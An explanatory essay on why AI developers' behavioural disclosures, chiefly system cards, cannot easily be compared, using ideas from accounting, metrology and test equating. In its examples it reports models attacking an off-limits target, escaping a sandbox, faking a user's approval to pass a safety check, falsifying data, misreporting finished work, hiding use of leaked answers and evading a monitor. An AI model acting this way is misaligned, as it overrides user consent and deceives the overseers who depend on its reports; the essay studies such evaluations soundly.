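# Why disclosures about AI behaviour follow no shared standard, and what would make them comparable

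## What AI developers publish about how their models behave

Behavioural transparency is the practice of publishing what an AI model does and tends to do, such as whether it deceives or flatters its users, refuses harmless requests or exceeds its instructions. Developers of the most capable models now publish a great deal of this material, mostly in system cards, the long reports on testing, risks and safeguards that accompany a new model. The rest appears in specifications, incident reports and outside assessors' reports. A disclosure is any such statement, whether it goes to the public or only to a regulator.

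A model's behaviour, or what it tends to do, is distinct from its capability, or what it can do, although one test may provide evidence about both. ExploitGym, an academic benchmark, measures capability by the share of hacking exercises in which a model breaks into a target and retrieves a hidden string of text, the flag. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a variant that also measures behaviour. OpenAI took the hardest exercises and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model was not supposed to attack. The models ran without production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, the setting at which they think longest. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Those results concern behaviour, whereas Astra's capture of the assigned flag in 1.3% of cases concerns capability. OpenAI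 adds that a zero on two planted services is limited evidence about what Astra would do elsewhere.

Training data disclosures describe what went into a model. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) recounts that California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets, and that the EU AI Act requires a similar summary for general-purpose models. A copyright holder may learn a lot from such a summary, but it does not show whether the finished model lies. Company policies cover the developer's own conduct. For example, the developer Anthropic commits in its Responsible Scaling Policy to testing its models against thresholds of catastrophic risk, but this commitment does not establish what the tests will find.

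Developers can be open about one of these subjects and closed about another. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Companies were most opaque about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. They tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but with limited detail on method.

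### Four kinds of document

A specification is a public statement of how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The spec covers how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models is a constitution.

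System cards report how models behave in tests, so readers use them to check whether a model follows its specification. Claude's constitution encourages the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looked for evidence of this in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The card reports that 43% of the transcripts from one large test scored 6 or higher out of 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 means that readings of the model's internal state connect that awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If that is right, the 43% figure is a reason to suspect a gap between intended and actual behaviour, but it doesn't show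 how large the gap is.

An incident report starts from something that has already gone wrong, so it can cover behaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI published an account of how its model GPT-4o came to flatter users. It also published a technical report on an incident of July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped a controlled environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The planted-flag test came out of that incident, which centred on difficult ExploitGym problems.

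Outside assessors produce the fourth kind of document. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, published a report on Anthropic a few days before the release of Claude 5.2, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026). A developer's own card may also summarise an assessor's findings, as the Astra card does with those of Apollo Research, a safety lab. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not regard rare misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days for its tests and Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

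*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, distinguishes behavioural evidence from process evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from using a model or reading test results and incident reports, while process evidence is about the procedures a developer follows. Behavioural transparency concerns behavioural evidence. Process evidence can make a claim about behaviour more or less believable but cannot replace it.

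### From model card to system card

The system card descends from a much shorter document. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, that a trained model should come with a standard description of itself. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists the contents:

- basic information about the model
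- intended uses, and unintended uses that the developer can predict
- performance, broken down by factors such as the affected group and the setting
- the training and evaluation data
- ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations

A sister proposal, the datasheet, did the same job for datasets.

In February 2022 Meta introduced system cards, arguing that a model seldom works alone. The same image classifier may help flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another, and a card for the classifier describes neither product. OpenAI later made a similar argument to NTIA, saying that the document should cover the whole system because a system's effects depend on its use and context, as well as on usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

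Meanwhile, some developers began to disclose less about training. Meta's card for its LLaMA model gave the share of each data source, such as 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method from its 2023 report on the model. NTIA was already complaining then that such differences made comparison difficult.

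Testing, by contrast, took up more and more pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, indexes 28 models from nine developers and lists the Astra card at 28,000 words. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* reports that the documents' purpose has also changed, and that developers now publish them when they release a model, for an audience that includes regulators and journalists as well as engineers.

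Merging several documents into one makes the results harder to interpret. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* argues that a model, a deployed system and a particular test are three different objects, and that a writer who conflates them can support a claim about one with evidence about another. A current system card contains all three, so readers have to check which one each number describes.

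### Inside one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is about 210 pages long. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos allows for vetted organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November versions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the newer card, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz works through headings that follow the same order as those in the September card.

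Most of the behavioural results are in section 6, the alignment assessment, which covers how far the model's behaviour departs from what its developer intends. Some others are in the chapters on harmful requests and on agents. Section 6 is nearly fifty pages long, compared with less than one page for the general description of the training data and process.

| Part of section 6 | What Anthropic did | One finding |
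|---|---|---|
| Reports from pilot use | Scanned internal traffic with an automated monitor; relayed an incident from an outside tester | In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox, the closed test environment |
| Training data review | Searched training episodes for cheating and lying | The model's final report contradicted its actual work in 0.18% of episodes, on tasks shared with earlier models |
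| Automated behavioral audit | Had other models probe the new one in about 4,100 simulated sessions | Slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, better than Claude Mythos 5 |
| Honesty and hallucinations | Asked factual questions, pressed the model to contradict its beliefs, left solutions lying about in coding tasks | The model used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time |
| Reliability of this alignment assessment | Translated the model's internal activity into words | An early snapshot reported test runs it had never made, and the readouts suggested it was aware of the invention |
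| Capabilities related to evading safeguards | Ordered the model to finish a harmful side task without alerting a monitor | It succeeded in about 13% of attempts with extended thinking and 22% without |

The last row describes a capability, since Anthropic instructed the model to deceive. The table includes it because every other row is less certain if a model can hide its behaviour.

The audit is the broadest of these exercises. It starts with about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by people. In each scenario, an investigator model plays the user, writes the standing instructions and supplies tools for the model under study, and it can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript out of 10 on several dozen dimensions, such as sycophancy, fraud and false claims of having finished a task. The judge applies nearly every dimension to every transcript,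 so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. For that reason, Anthropic calls the absolute values of some scores "difficult to interpret" and treats them as useful mainly for comparing models. The comparisons it draws from the audit are between Claude models.

Averages of this kind don't show what individual failures looked like, and Anthropic also describes single cases. In one, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and Fable 5.1 passed the check by supplying a quotation that the user had never written. The account doesn't show how often this happens. The only information on frequency is the company's estimate that such workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

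The chapter on model welfare also includes interviews in which an automated interviewer asks the model about its own circumstances. Mythos 5.1 described its circumstances in mildly positive terms, and often noted that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Interviews are good evidence of little beyond what a model says about itself. Developers also publish overall judgements, which no single test produces. Anthropic, for example, has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

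Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, using Claude models for much of the work. Claude Mythos 5 was both an investigator and the judge in the audit. One concern is that Claude models may judge other Claude models too leniently. Anthropic tested for this and found a clear bias in Mythos 5.1, of about 0.1 points out of ten, but in no other model since Opus 4.7, including the judge, Mythos 5.

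Mythos 5 also reviewed a draft of the section, with access to many of the company's internal discussions. Its review found the draft accurate but raised reservations about what had been selected, because staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two other observations that the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe those two observations. Anthropic also says that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught the sandbox incident and the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

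### Evaluation, test conditions, denominator

An evaluation is a procedure for testing a model. It consists of tasks, conditions, a scoring rule and a scorer. In one of the simplest evaluations in OpenAI's card, the model receives a question that calls for a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

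Test conditions are everything about a test that can change its result, from the model version to the wording of the prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went out of bounds, for instance by attacking outside open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. The rate fell to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly.

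A rate's denominator is the set of cases it is calculated from. Anthropic ran a classifier over training episodes to find those in which a model used or looked for credentials it should not have. On a fixed set of older training environments, the classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1. Over the model's full training mix, which includes newer environments, it flagged 0.43% of episodes. Both figures are correct, so a developer could publish only the first without saying anything false.

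All three terms matter when a reader compares two cards. OpenAI used simulation to estimate how often GPT-6 Astra misbehaves in coding work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and kept each conversation fixed up to the final turn. GPT-6 Astra then rewrote that turn while another model simulated the tools, and a monitor graded the result for severity from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 tasks, or 0.063%, at severity 3 or above, where 3 is the level at which a reasonable user would strongly object. Anthropic's figure for how often Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in internal use is below 0.01%.

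The two numbers are not directly comparable, even though the companies published these documents two days apart, about rival models and much the same kinds of conduct. Astra's figure is more than six times the other model's, but OpenAI counted tasks and Anthropic counted completions. OpenAI ran its monitor on simulated turns, while Anthropic ran its monitor on a mix of live traffic and test transcripts. Each company also decided for itself what to count as misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions readers against directly comparing its new safety scores even with those in its own earlier cards.

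## What it means for two disclosures to be comparable

Two disclosures are comparable when a reader can attribute a difference between them to the models rather than to differences in testing or reporting. Readers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards cannot tell whether the gap between the companies' misbehaviour rates comes from the models or from the way each company counted. Comparability is a property of a pair of disclosures, so a card can be comparable with the same company's previous card but not with a rival's.

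### A common format

Writers on AI disclosure often use "comparability" to mean something easier to achieve. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, define it as the use of standardised topics and formats, which lets readers follow one company over time and compare it with others. They list uniform methods separately, under consistency, and ask for them only from one year to the next.

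Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, ask that documentation be comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Documentation is comparable, in their sense, if it has similar components to other documentation and follows a well-defined format in process, content and presentation. "Process" here means how a team writes its documentation, for example when it starts and whose expertise it draws on, and not how the team tests.

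Chmielinski and colleagues want a base set of facts about every dataset, model and system, such as its intended use, but they think a standard for all contexts is probably not feasible. A program that looks for cancer in scans should report how many cancers it catches, because missing one is so harmful. Overall accuracy may suit a spam filter better, since discarding a genuine email can be as bad as letting spam through. Whoever fills in a common format may also have to leave out details that matter for only one system.

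A shared format helps readers find the numbers, but it can't make them comparable. Suppose two companies' cards had the same row, "deceives the user in coding tasks", with 4% in one and 9% in the other. If the second company had chosen tasks that gave its model more reason to deceive, the matching rows would mislead readers more than two differently worded paragraphs would, because readers would be more likely to compare them. Results can also be comparable without a shared format. If two companies ran the same test in the same way, readers could compare the results even if one appeared in a table and the other in a footnote, though the footnote would be harder to find.

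### Same events, same statements

Accountants have worked on comparability for decades. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets accounting standards for US companies, defines it in its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) as the quality that enables users to identify and understand similarities and differences among items. The IFRS Foundation's *Comparability of disclosures* shows that the international framework has the same definition.

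FASB treats consistency, which is using the same methods for the same items, as a means to comparability rather than the same thing. It also distinguishes comparability from uniformity, because in comparable information "like things must look alike and different things must look different." If every lab had to publish a single misbehaviour score, the scores would be uniform, but a model that lies to its users could get the same score as one that deletes their files by accident.

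FASB accepts that the same thing can be faithfully depicted in several ways, but warns that permitting alternative methods reduces comparability. Disclosing the method can make up for part of the loss. A reader who knows that one lab switched off its safeguards for a test can make some allowance for that, but can't tell from that alone how large the effect was.

In this scheme, completeness is separate from comparability. A depiction is complete when it includes everything a user needs to understand the thing depicted, and a reader can judge that without a second report. The more complete figure is not always the more comparable one. Anthropic gives two figures for misuse of credentials by Mythos 5.1. The figure from the fixed set of older training environments is a better basis for comparison with another model trained in them, while the figure from the full training mix gives a more complete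 picture of Mythos 5.1 itself.

FASB's wording leaves open how to measure comparability. *The Benefits of Financial Statement Comparability* (De Franco, Kothari and Verdi, 2011) defines it more precisely by treating a firm's accounting system as a function that turns economic events into financial statements. Two firms have comparable systems if they would produce similar statements for the same events.

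We can't observe how one firm's accountants would have reported another firm's events, so De Franco and colleagues estimated it. They used stock returns as a proxy for events and earnings as a proxy for financial statements. For each firm, they fitted a line relating earnings to returns over 16 quarters. They then predicted earnings from firm i's returns twice, once with firm i's line and once with firm j's, and averaged the gaps between the two sets of predictions. The smaller the average gap, the more comparable the firms. An increase of one standard deviation in comparability went with a modest 5% increase in the probability that an analyst writing about one firm would use the other as a benchmark.

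This approach judges comparability by the results that methods produce, not by the methods themselves. Two firms can value their inventory by different rules and still report the same figure if prices and inventory levels are constant. Likewise, two labs can word their prompts differently and get the same rate of deception from the same model. Different methods are a reason to suspect that two results aren't comparable, but someone has to test the same model with both methods to find out.

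### Splitting a difference in two

The same idea gives a simple identity for AI disclosures. Let R_A(a) be what lab A's procedure reports for its own model, a, and let R_B(b) be what lab B's procedure reports for its model, b. These are the two published figures. Let R_A(b) be what lab A's procedure would report for lab B's model. Subtracting R_A(b) from the published difference and adding it back gives:

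R_A(a) − R_B(b) = [R_A(a) − R_A(b)] + [R_A(b) − R_B(b)]

The first bracket changes only the model, so it is the model difference, and the second changes only the procedure, so it is the reporting difference. "Procedure" covers everything between the model and the reported number, including the choice of denominator. The two disclosures are comparable if the reporting difference is negligible compared with the model difference, or if readers know its size and can subtract it.

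In the following example, all the figures are fictitious. Each is the share of tasks in which a model deceives the user.

| | Lab A's procedure | Lab B's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Model a | 4% (published) | 7% (unpublished) |
| Model b | 3% (unpublished) | 9% (published) |

On lab A's test, model a deceives slightly more than model b, at 4% compared with 3%. A reader who sees only the published figures, 4% for model a and 9% for model b, will conclude that model a deceives less, by five percentage points. This published difference of −5 points is the sum of a model difference of 4 − 3 = +1 point and a reporting difference of 3 − 9 = −6 points.

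System cards seldom include the missing figure, R_A(b), although labs have sometimes run their tests on each other's models. R_A(b) corresponds to what De Franco and colleagues estimated when they applied one firm's accounting to another firm's stock returns.

The remaining cell of the table completes lab B's results, which are 7% for model a and 9% for model b. Model a therefore deceives less than model b on lab B's test, but more on lab A's. Both labs could be right. Perhaps lab A's tasks are mostly about coding, where model a is weaker, and lab B's are mostly about customer service. Switching from lab A's procedure to lab B's adds three points to model a's rate and six to model b's, so no fixed correction would convert one lab's figures into the other's. If the switch added the same amount to every model, both tests would show the same difference between the models. Otherwise, a difference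 between the models applies only to the test used to measure it. If lab A's tasks are mostly about coding, a reader can conclude that model a deceives more in coding tasks, but not that it is more deceptive overall.

### Similar results

The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, is published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). It defines *metrological comparability of measurement results* as traceability to the same reference. Comparable results need not be similar. The distance from the Earth to the Moon is about a thousand times the distance from Paris to London, but the two are comparable because both trace back to the metre.

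Comparability requires what JCGM calls *metrological traceability*, a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations from the result to a reference, with each link contributing to the uncertainty. The reference can be a unit, such as the metre, or a measurement procedure. A procedure looks more promising for behaviour. Nobody has a unit of deception, but several labs could run the same published test alongside their own and work out how the results relate. JCGM adds that traceability does not guarantee adequate precision or the absence of mistakes. If every model recognised the reference test as a test and behaved well for that reason, the results would be comparable but of little use.

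The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry has a separate term, *metrological compatibility of measurement results*, for results that are close enough to agree. Two results are compatible when the difference between them is smaller than a chosen multiple of that difference's standard uncertainty. In the fictitious example, lab A's procedure put the models at 4% and 3%. If each figure came from 1,000 independent trials, the standard uncertainty of the difference would be about 0.8 percentage points. The one-point difference is well within twice that, so chance could easily account for it. With 10,000 trials each, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.26 points, and the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. The identity holds for any figures, so readers still need to know how much of the "model difference" is noise.

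### Fungible disclosures

Two disclosures are fungible when one can replace the other in a given decision, which is a stronger condition than being comparable. Suppose a company will buy a model only if it deceives users in fewer than one task in 1,000, or 0.1%. Two labs run the same test under the same conditions and find no deception, but one does 200 runs and the other 20,000. The results are comparable because the procedure favours neither model. But by the usual 95% standard, finding no deception in 200 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, compared with about 0.015% for 20,000 runs. Only the larger test can support the purchase, because only its upper limit is below 0.1%.

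IUPAC's *metrological equivalence of measurement results* is close to this idea. Results for the same quantity are equivalent if they are compatible and each is acceptable for the same specified use. Two results are either equivalent or not, but the answer can depend on the use. For example, someone who wanted only to screen out models that deceive in a tenth of tasks could rely on either of the two zeros.

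Educational testers have the most experience of making results interchangeable, because large testing programmes need many versions, or forms, of one exam. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, calls the strongest kind of connection equating. Once testers have equated form X to form Y, the converted X scores can replace Y scores for any purpose. Links between different tests give weaker results. They may make scores comparable, but only for a particular group of test takers. Moses lists six requirements for equating:

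- The forms measure the same thing.
- Test takers sit them under the same conditions.
- The forms are equally reliable, and highly so.
- At every level of ability, it makes no difference to test takers which form they get.
- The conversion is the same whichever group of test takers it comes from.
- Converting from X to Y is the exact reverse of converting from Y to X.

Moses describes these as aspirations that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) makes a similar point by comparing tests with thermometers. An exact formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so a person used to Fahrenheit can learn that 30 degrees Celsius is hot and not two degrees below freezing, but any such formula between two educational tests is an estimate.

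Small changes in conditions can spoil a comparison. In 1984 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of what pupils know, made several changes to the way it measured reading. Its 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Investigators found several very small effects that could not have caused the losses individually but together made a substantial difference. A lab that changes several minor settings between two system cards runs the same risk.

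The reliability requirement matters because developers can otherwise benefit from choosing a less reliable test. The National Research Council recounts testing lore that a candidate who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable form of a test, which offers a better chance of a high score by luck. AI developers can make a similar choice because they decide how many runs to do. A model that deceives in 1% of runs has about a 13% chance of showing no deception in 200 runs, and almost no chance in 20,000.

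The requirement about groups is hard to meet even with very similar tests. In the 1970s, researchers put eight reading tests on one scale by giving different combinations of them to 21 groups of about 5,000 American pupils each. The relationships between the tests were reasonably similar for boys and girls but not across racial groups. For AI, the group is the set of models used to work out the conversion. In the fictitious example, the gap between the two labs' procedures was three points for one model and six for the other, so a conversion based on lab A's models would have been wrong for lab B's. Researchers who statistically link capability benchmarks face the same difficulty.

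### Scope, measurement and weight

In AI, differences in reporting are usually hard to tell apart from differences between models, because each developer mostly reports on its own models. The two are easier to separate in ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record, because several agencies rate the same firms. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms, so none of the disagreement over a given firm could come from the firm itself. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, against 0.99 for credit ratings.

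Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories, averaged each agency's indicators within a category, and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. This let them separate three sources of disagreement between the agencies. The AI examples in the table are additions for illustration.

| Source | In ESG ratings | In AI disclosures | Average share of ESG disagreement |
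|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying and another ignores it | One card covers flattery and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | One lab counts deceptive tasks, another deceptive completions | 56% |
| Weight | One agency lets labour practices count for more than lobbying | One lab's overall risk rating depends more on sabotage than on lying | 6% |

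The agencies disagreed even about plain facts. Whether a company has separate people as chair and chief executive is a matter of public record, but the agencies' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.59. Berg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to what they call the rater effect, in which an agency that scored a firm highly in one category tended to score it highly in others too. The effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores.

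The exact split depends on the method and the choice of categories. In an alternative calculation based on regression, scope mattered as much as measurement, although weight remained minor. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between agencies, and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. The shares also vary between pairs of agencies. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between two ratings from the same provider, probably because they used much the same data to cover different subjects.

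These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much each source would contribute in AI, but the three sources still apply. A common list of behaviours would probably solve only part of the problem, because labs could still measure each behaviour differently. Weight might matter more than it does for ESG ratings, because even a single rate can depend on an unstated mix of cases. Suppose two labs test a fictitious model that deceives in 10% of coding tasks and 2% of ordinary conversations. A lab that tests equal numbers of each would report 6%, while a lab whose test has one coding task in ten would report 2.8%, even though both covered the same behaviours and scored every case the same way.

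### Hard cases

Sometimes it isn't obvious what counts as the model and what counts as the reporting. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit asked seven chatbots about voting. McQue (2026) reported the results for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, about one in three of Claude's answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results from the ordinary website.

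Whether missing safeguards spoil the comparison depends on its purpose. Voters use the finished product, so a test meant for them should include the safeguards they would get. A researcher studying the underlying models should remove the safeguards from all of them. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are an extreme case because they differ only in their safeguards, so any systematic difference between them on a hacking test comes from the safeguards. That difference matters to someone choosing between the products, but someone studying the model should treat it as a difference in reporting. Applying the definition therefore requires each disclosure to state whether it describes a bare model or a model with particular safeguards. The nonprofit's check on the website was the right kind of evidence because it kept the model the same and changed only how it was accessed.

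Developers may also disagree about whether a behaviour is a fault. McQue reported that chatbots recommend candidates to voters. One lab might forbid this while another intends its model to answer when a user asks whom to vote for. Suppose, in another fictitious example, that both models recommend a candidate in 30% of such conversations. If each lab publishes the rate at which its model departs from intended behaviour, the first will report 30% and the second 0%. The first lab's procedure would also give the second model 30%, so the whole gap is a reporting difference. If both labs instead publish how often their models recommend a candidate, the figures will match and readers can decide whether 30% is too high. The rate of departures is still worth publishing as a measure of how well each lab gets the behaviour it wants.

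A behaviour is harder to describe neutrally when its name already contains a judgement. A refusal is excessive only if the request was harmless, and two labs may sincerely disagree about which requests are harmless. They could still make their results comparable by using the same requests and publishing the refusal rate for each kind of request, so that readers could decide for themselves which refusals were excessive.

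The identity cannot be applied to disclosures without numbers. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". If another lab honestly rated the risk from its own model as "very low", the difference might come from the models or from how the two labs use the words. It still makes sense to ask the question behind the identity, which is what Anthropic's assessors would have said about the other model.

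Survey respondents who give the same answer about their political freedom or efficacy, the sense of having a say in government, may mean different things by it. To correct for this, King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, also asked respondents to rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of hypothetical people. Everyone rates the same vignettes, so differences in those ratings show who has stricter standards. In an example from a Harvard blog post, *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, people in China reported more political efficacy than people in Mexico. The correction reversed the order, because the Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counted as efficacy.

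Labs could make their risk ratings easier to compare by also rating a shared set of fictional models, each with a described record of incidents and test results. If one lab rated a fictional model "low" risk and another rated it "moderate", readers would know which lab was stricter. The method works only if each lab judges its own model by the standard it applied to the fictional ones, which is hard to expect of a lab with a product to release. Even then, readers could tell only which model was riskier according to the labs' judgements, not by how much.

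## How far today's system cards can be compared

Free Systems collected the evidence about each new model to summarise it on a trading card. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards average about 30,700 words, compared with about 21,600 across all 22 documents, so the others must be much shorter.

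The cards also serve different purposes. Some consist mainly of capability benchmarks, while others give more space to safety tests, behaviour or the decision to release. The number of quantitative tests ranges from a handful to dozens. Campsie and colleagues conclude that even when two new models both have long tables of results, there can be little clean evidence for comparing them directly. When two cards report the same benchmark, the labs may have run it with different reasoning effort, a different subset of the tasks or different scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps).

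Campsie and colleagues don't consider a lab's own test a bad one. Labs often write new tests because the old ones no longer capture the risks they care about, or because every recent model scores near the top on them. But each new test interrupts the series of results that readers could have followed from one model to the next.

### Scores for how much companies disclose

Two projects have scored disclosure numerically. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on 100 indicators, each defined by a piece of information and what counts as disclosing it. They cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. IBM received 95 points, the highest score in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney received 14 each.

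A company can earn points on the Index for describing its tests even if no other company tests the same way. The Index also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model scored higher than another on a shared benchmark because it was more capable or because it had seen more of the answers in training.

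The Index's results are hard to compare across years. Its average fell from 58 to 40, but between the two editions the team rewrote many indicators and added companies. The team also gathered the information itself for six companies, after relying in 2024 on reports that companies submitted. Six companies that appeared in both editions lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral), so newcomers with low scores can't explain the whole fall. The new indicators may explain some of it.

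*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) automated the scoring of developers' disclosures. For each item on its list, a program searches public sources for what the developer has published. Three language models then label the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Deception, hallucinations and child safety are each worth 4 points out of 100, so the 50 models could have earned a total of 200 points on each topic. They lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

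Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and the documentation for five leading models. They found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and information about evaluation under 52.

The two projects gave xAI very different scores, 14 out of 100 on the Index and about 80% in the Atlas. The Index scores a company, and 34 of its indicators concern data, computing power and other resources. The Atlas scores the documentation of models and gives 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks. xAI may also have published more between the two assessments, since the Index team finished scoring before October 2025 and the Atlas draws on a model card from that November. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as the first xAI model with extensive documentation. A reader would therefore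 draw a different conclusion about xAI's openness from each of the three sources.

Two cards could get perfect scores on either scale and still not be comparable. Suppose one lab reports in detail how often its model lies about finished coding work, and another reports in the same detail how often its model bluffs in a negotiation game. Both would earn all 4 of the Atlas's points for deception, but readers couldn't tell which model deceives more.

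### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

A more demanding approach is to ask what a reader needs to know about each test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives that apply depending on who graded the answers and whether people also took the test. The criteria were written for tests of capability, but most would suit a test of deception equally well.

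| Part of STREAM | What a model report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat that the test concerns; which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions; the scoring method; where the grading criteria came from and how the developer checked their quality; who or what graded the answers, by what process, and how well graders agreed |
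| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the techniques used |
| Performance | Typical statistics, such as the mean or maximum; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people performed, who they were and how their test differed; or why there is no human baseline, and another point of comparison |
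| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; predictions about near-term performance; the time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

For each criterion, McCaslin and colleagues list a minimum, which earns partial credit, and further details that earn full credit. If a detail could help an attacker, they recommend that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

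STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer could satisfy every criterion while describing a poor test. Two developers could also satisfy every criterion while describing different tests, but readers could at least see the differences and judge which might matter.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard all three had worked on, to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the results show what developers did without it. The researchers chose unusually detailed reports, and other companies were disclosing less.

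For most tests, two of the researchers judged each criterion independently. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Only one of them initially assessed the Gemini report, because time was short.

Reed and colleagues first scored each criterion by its best reporting anywhere in the three documents. On that basis, developers had at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, 8 of them fully. No single test did as well. The best-reported test in the Opus 4 document at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, the best in OpenAI's o3 document met 11 of the 20 that applied, and the best in Gemini's met 5 of 19. Detail also varied within the o3 document, where another test met only 8 of 22.

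None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete description of the results that would have led to a different conclusion. The incomplete accounts of elicitation hinder comparison most, because prompts, tools and computing time can all change a score. Developers may have withheld these details because they are commercially valuable or could help attackers.

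All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google published confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic published experts' scores but no confidence intervals. Readers therefore could not see both how precise a model's score was and how it compared with the experts' scores.

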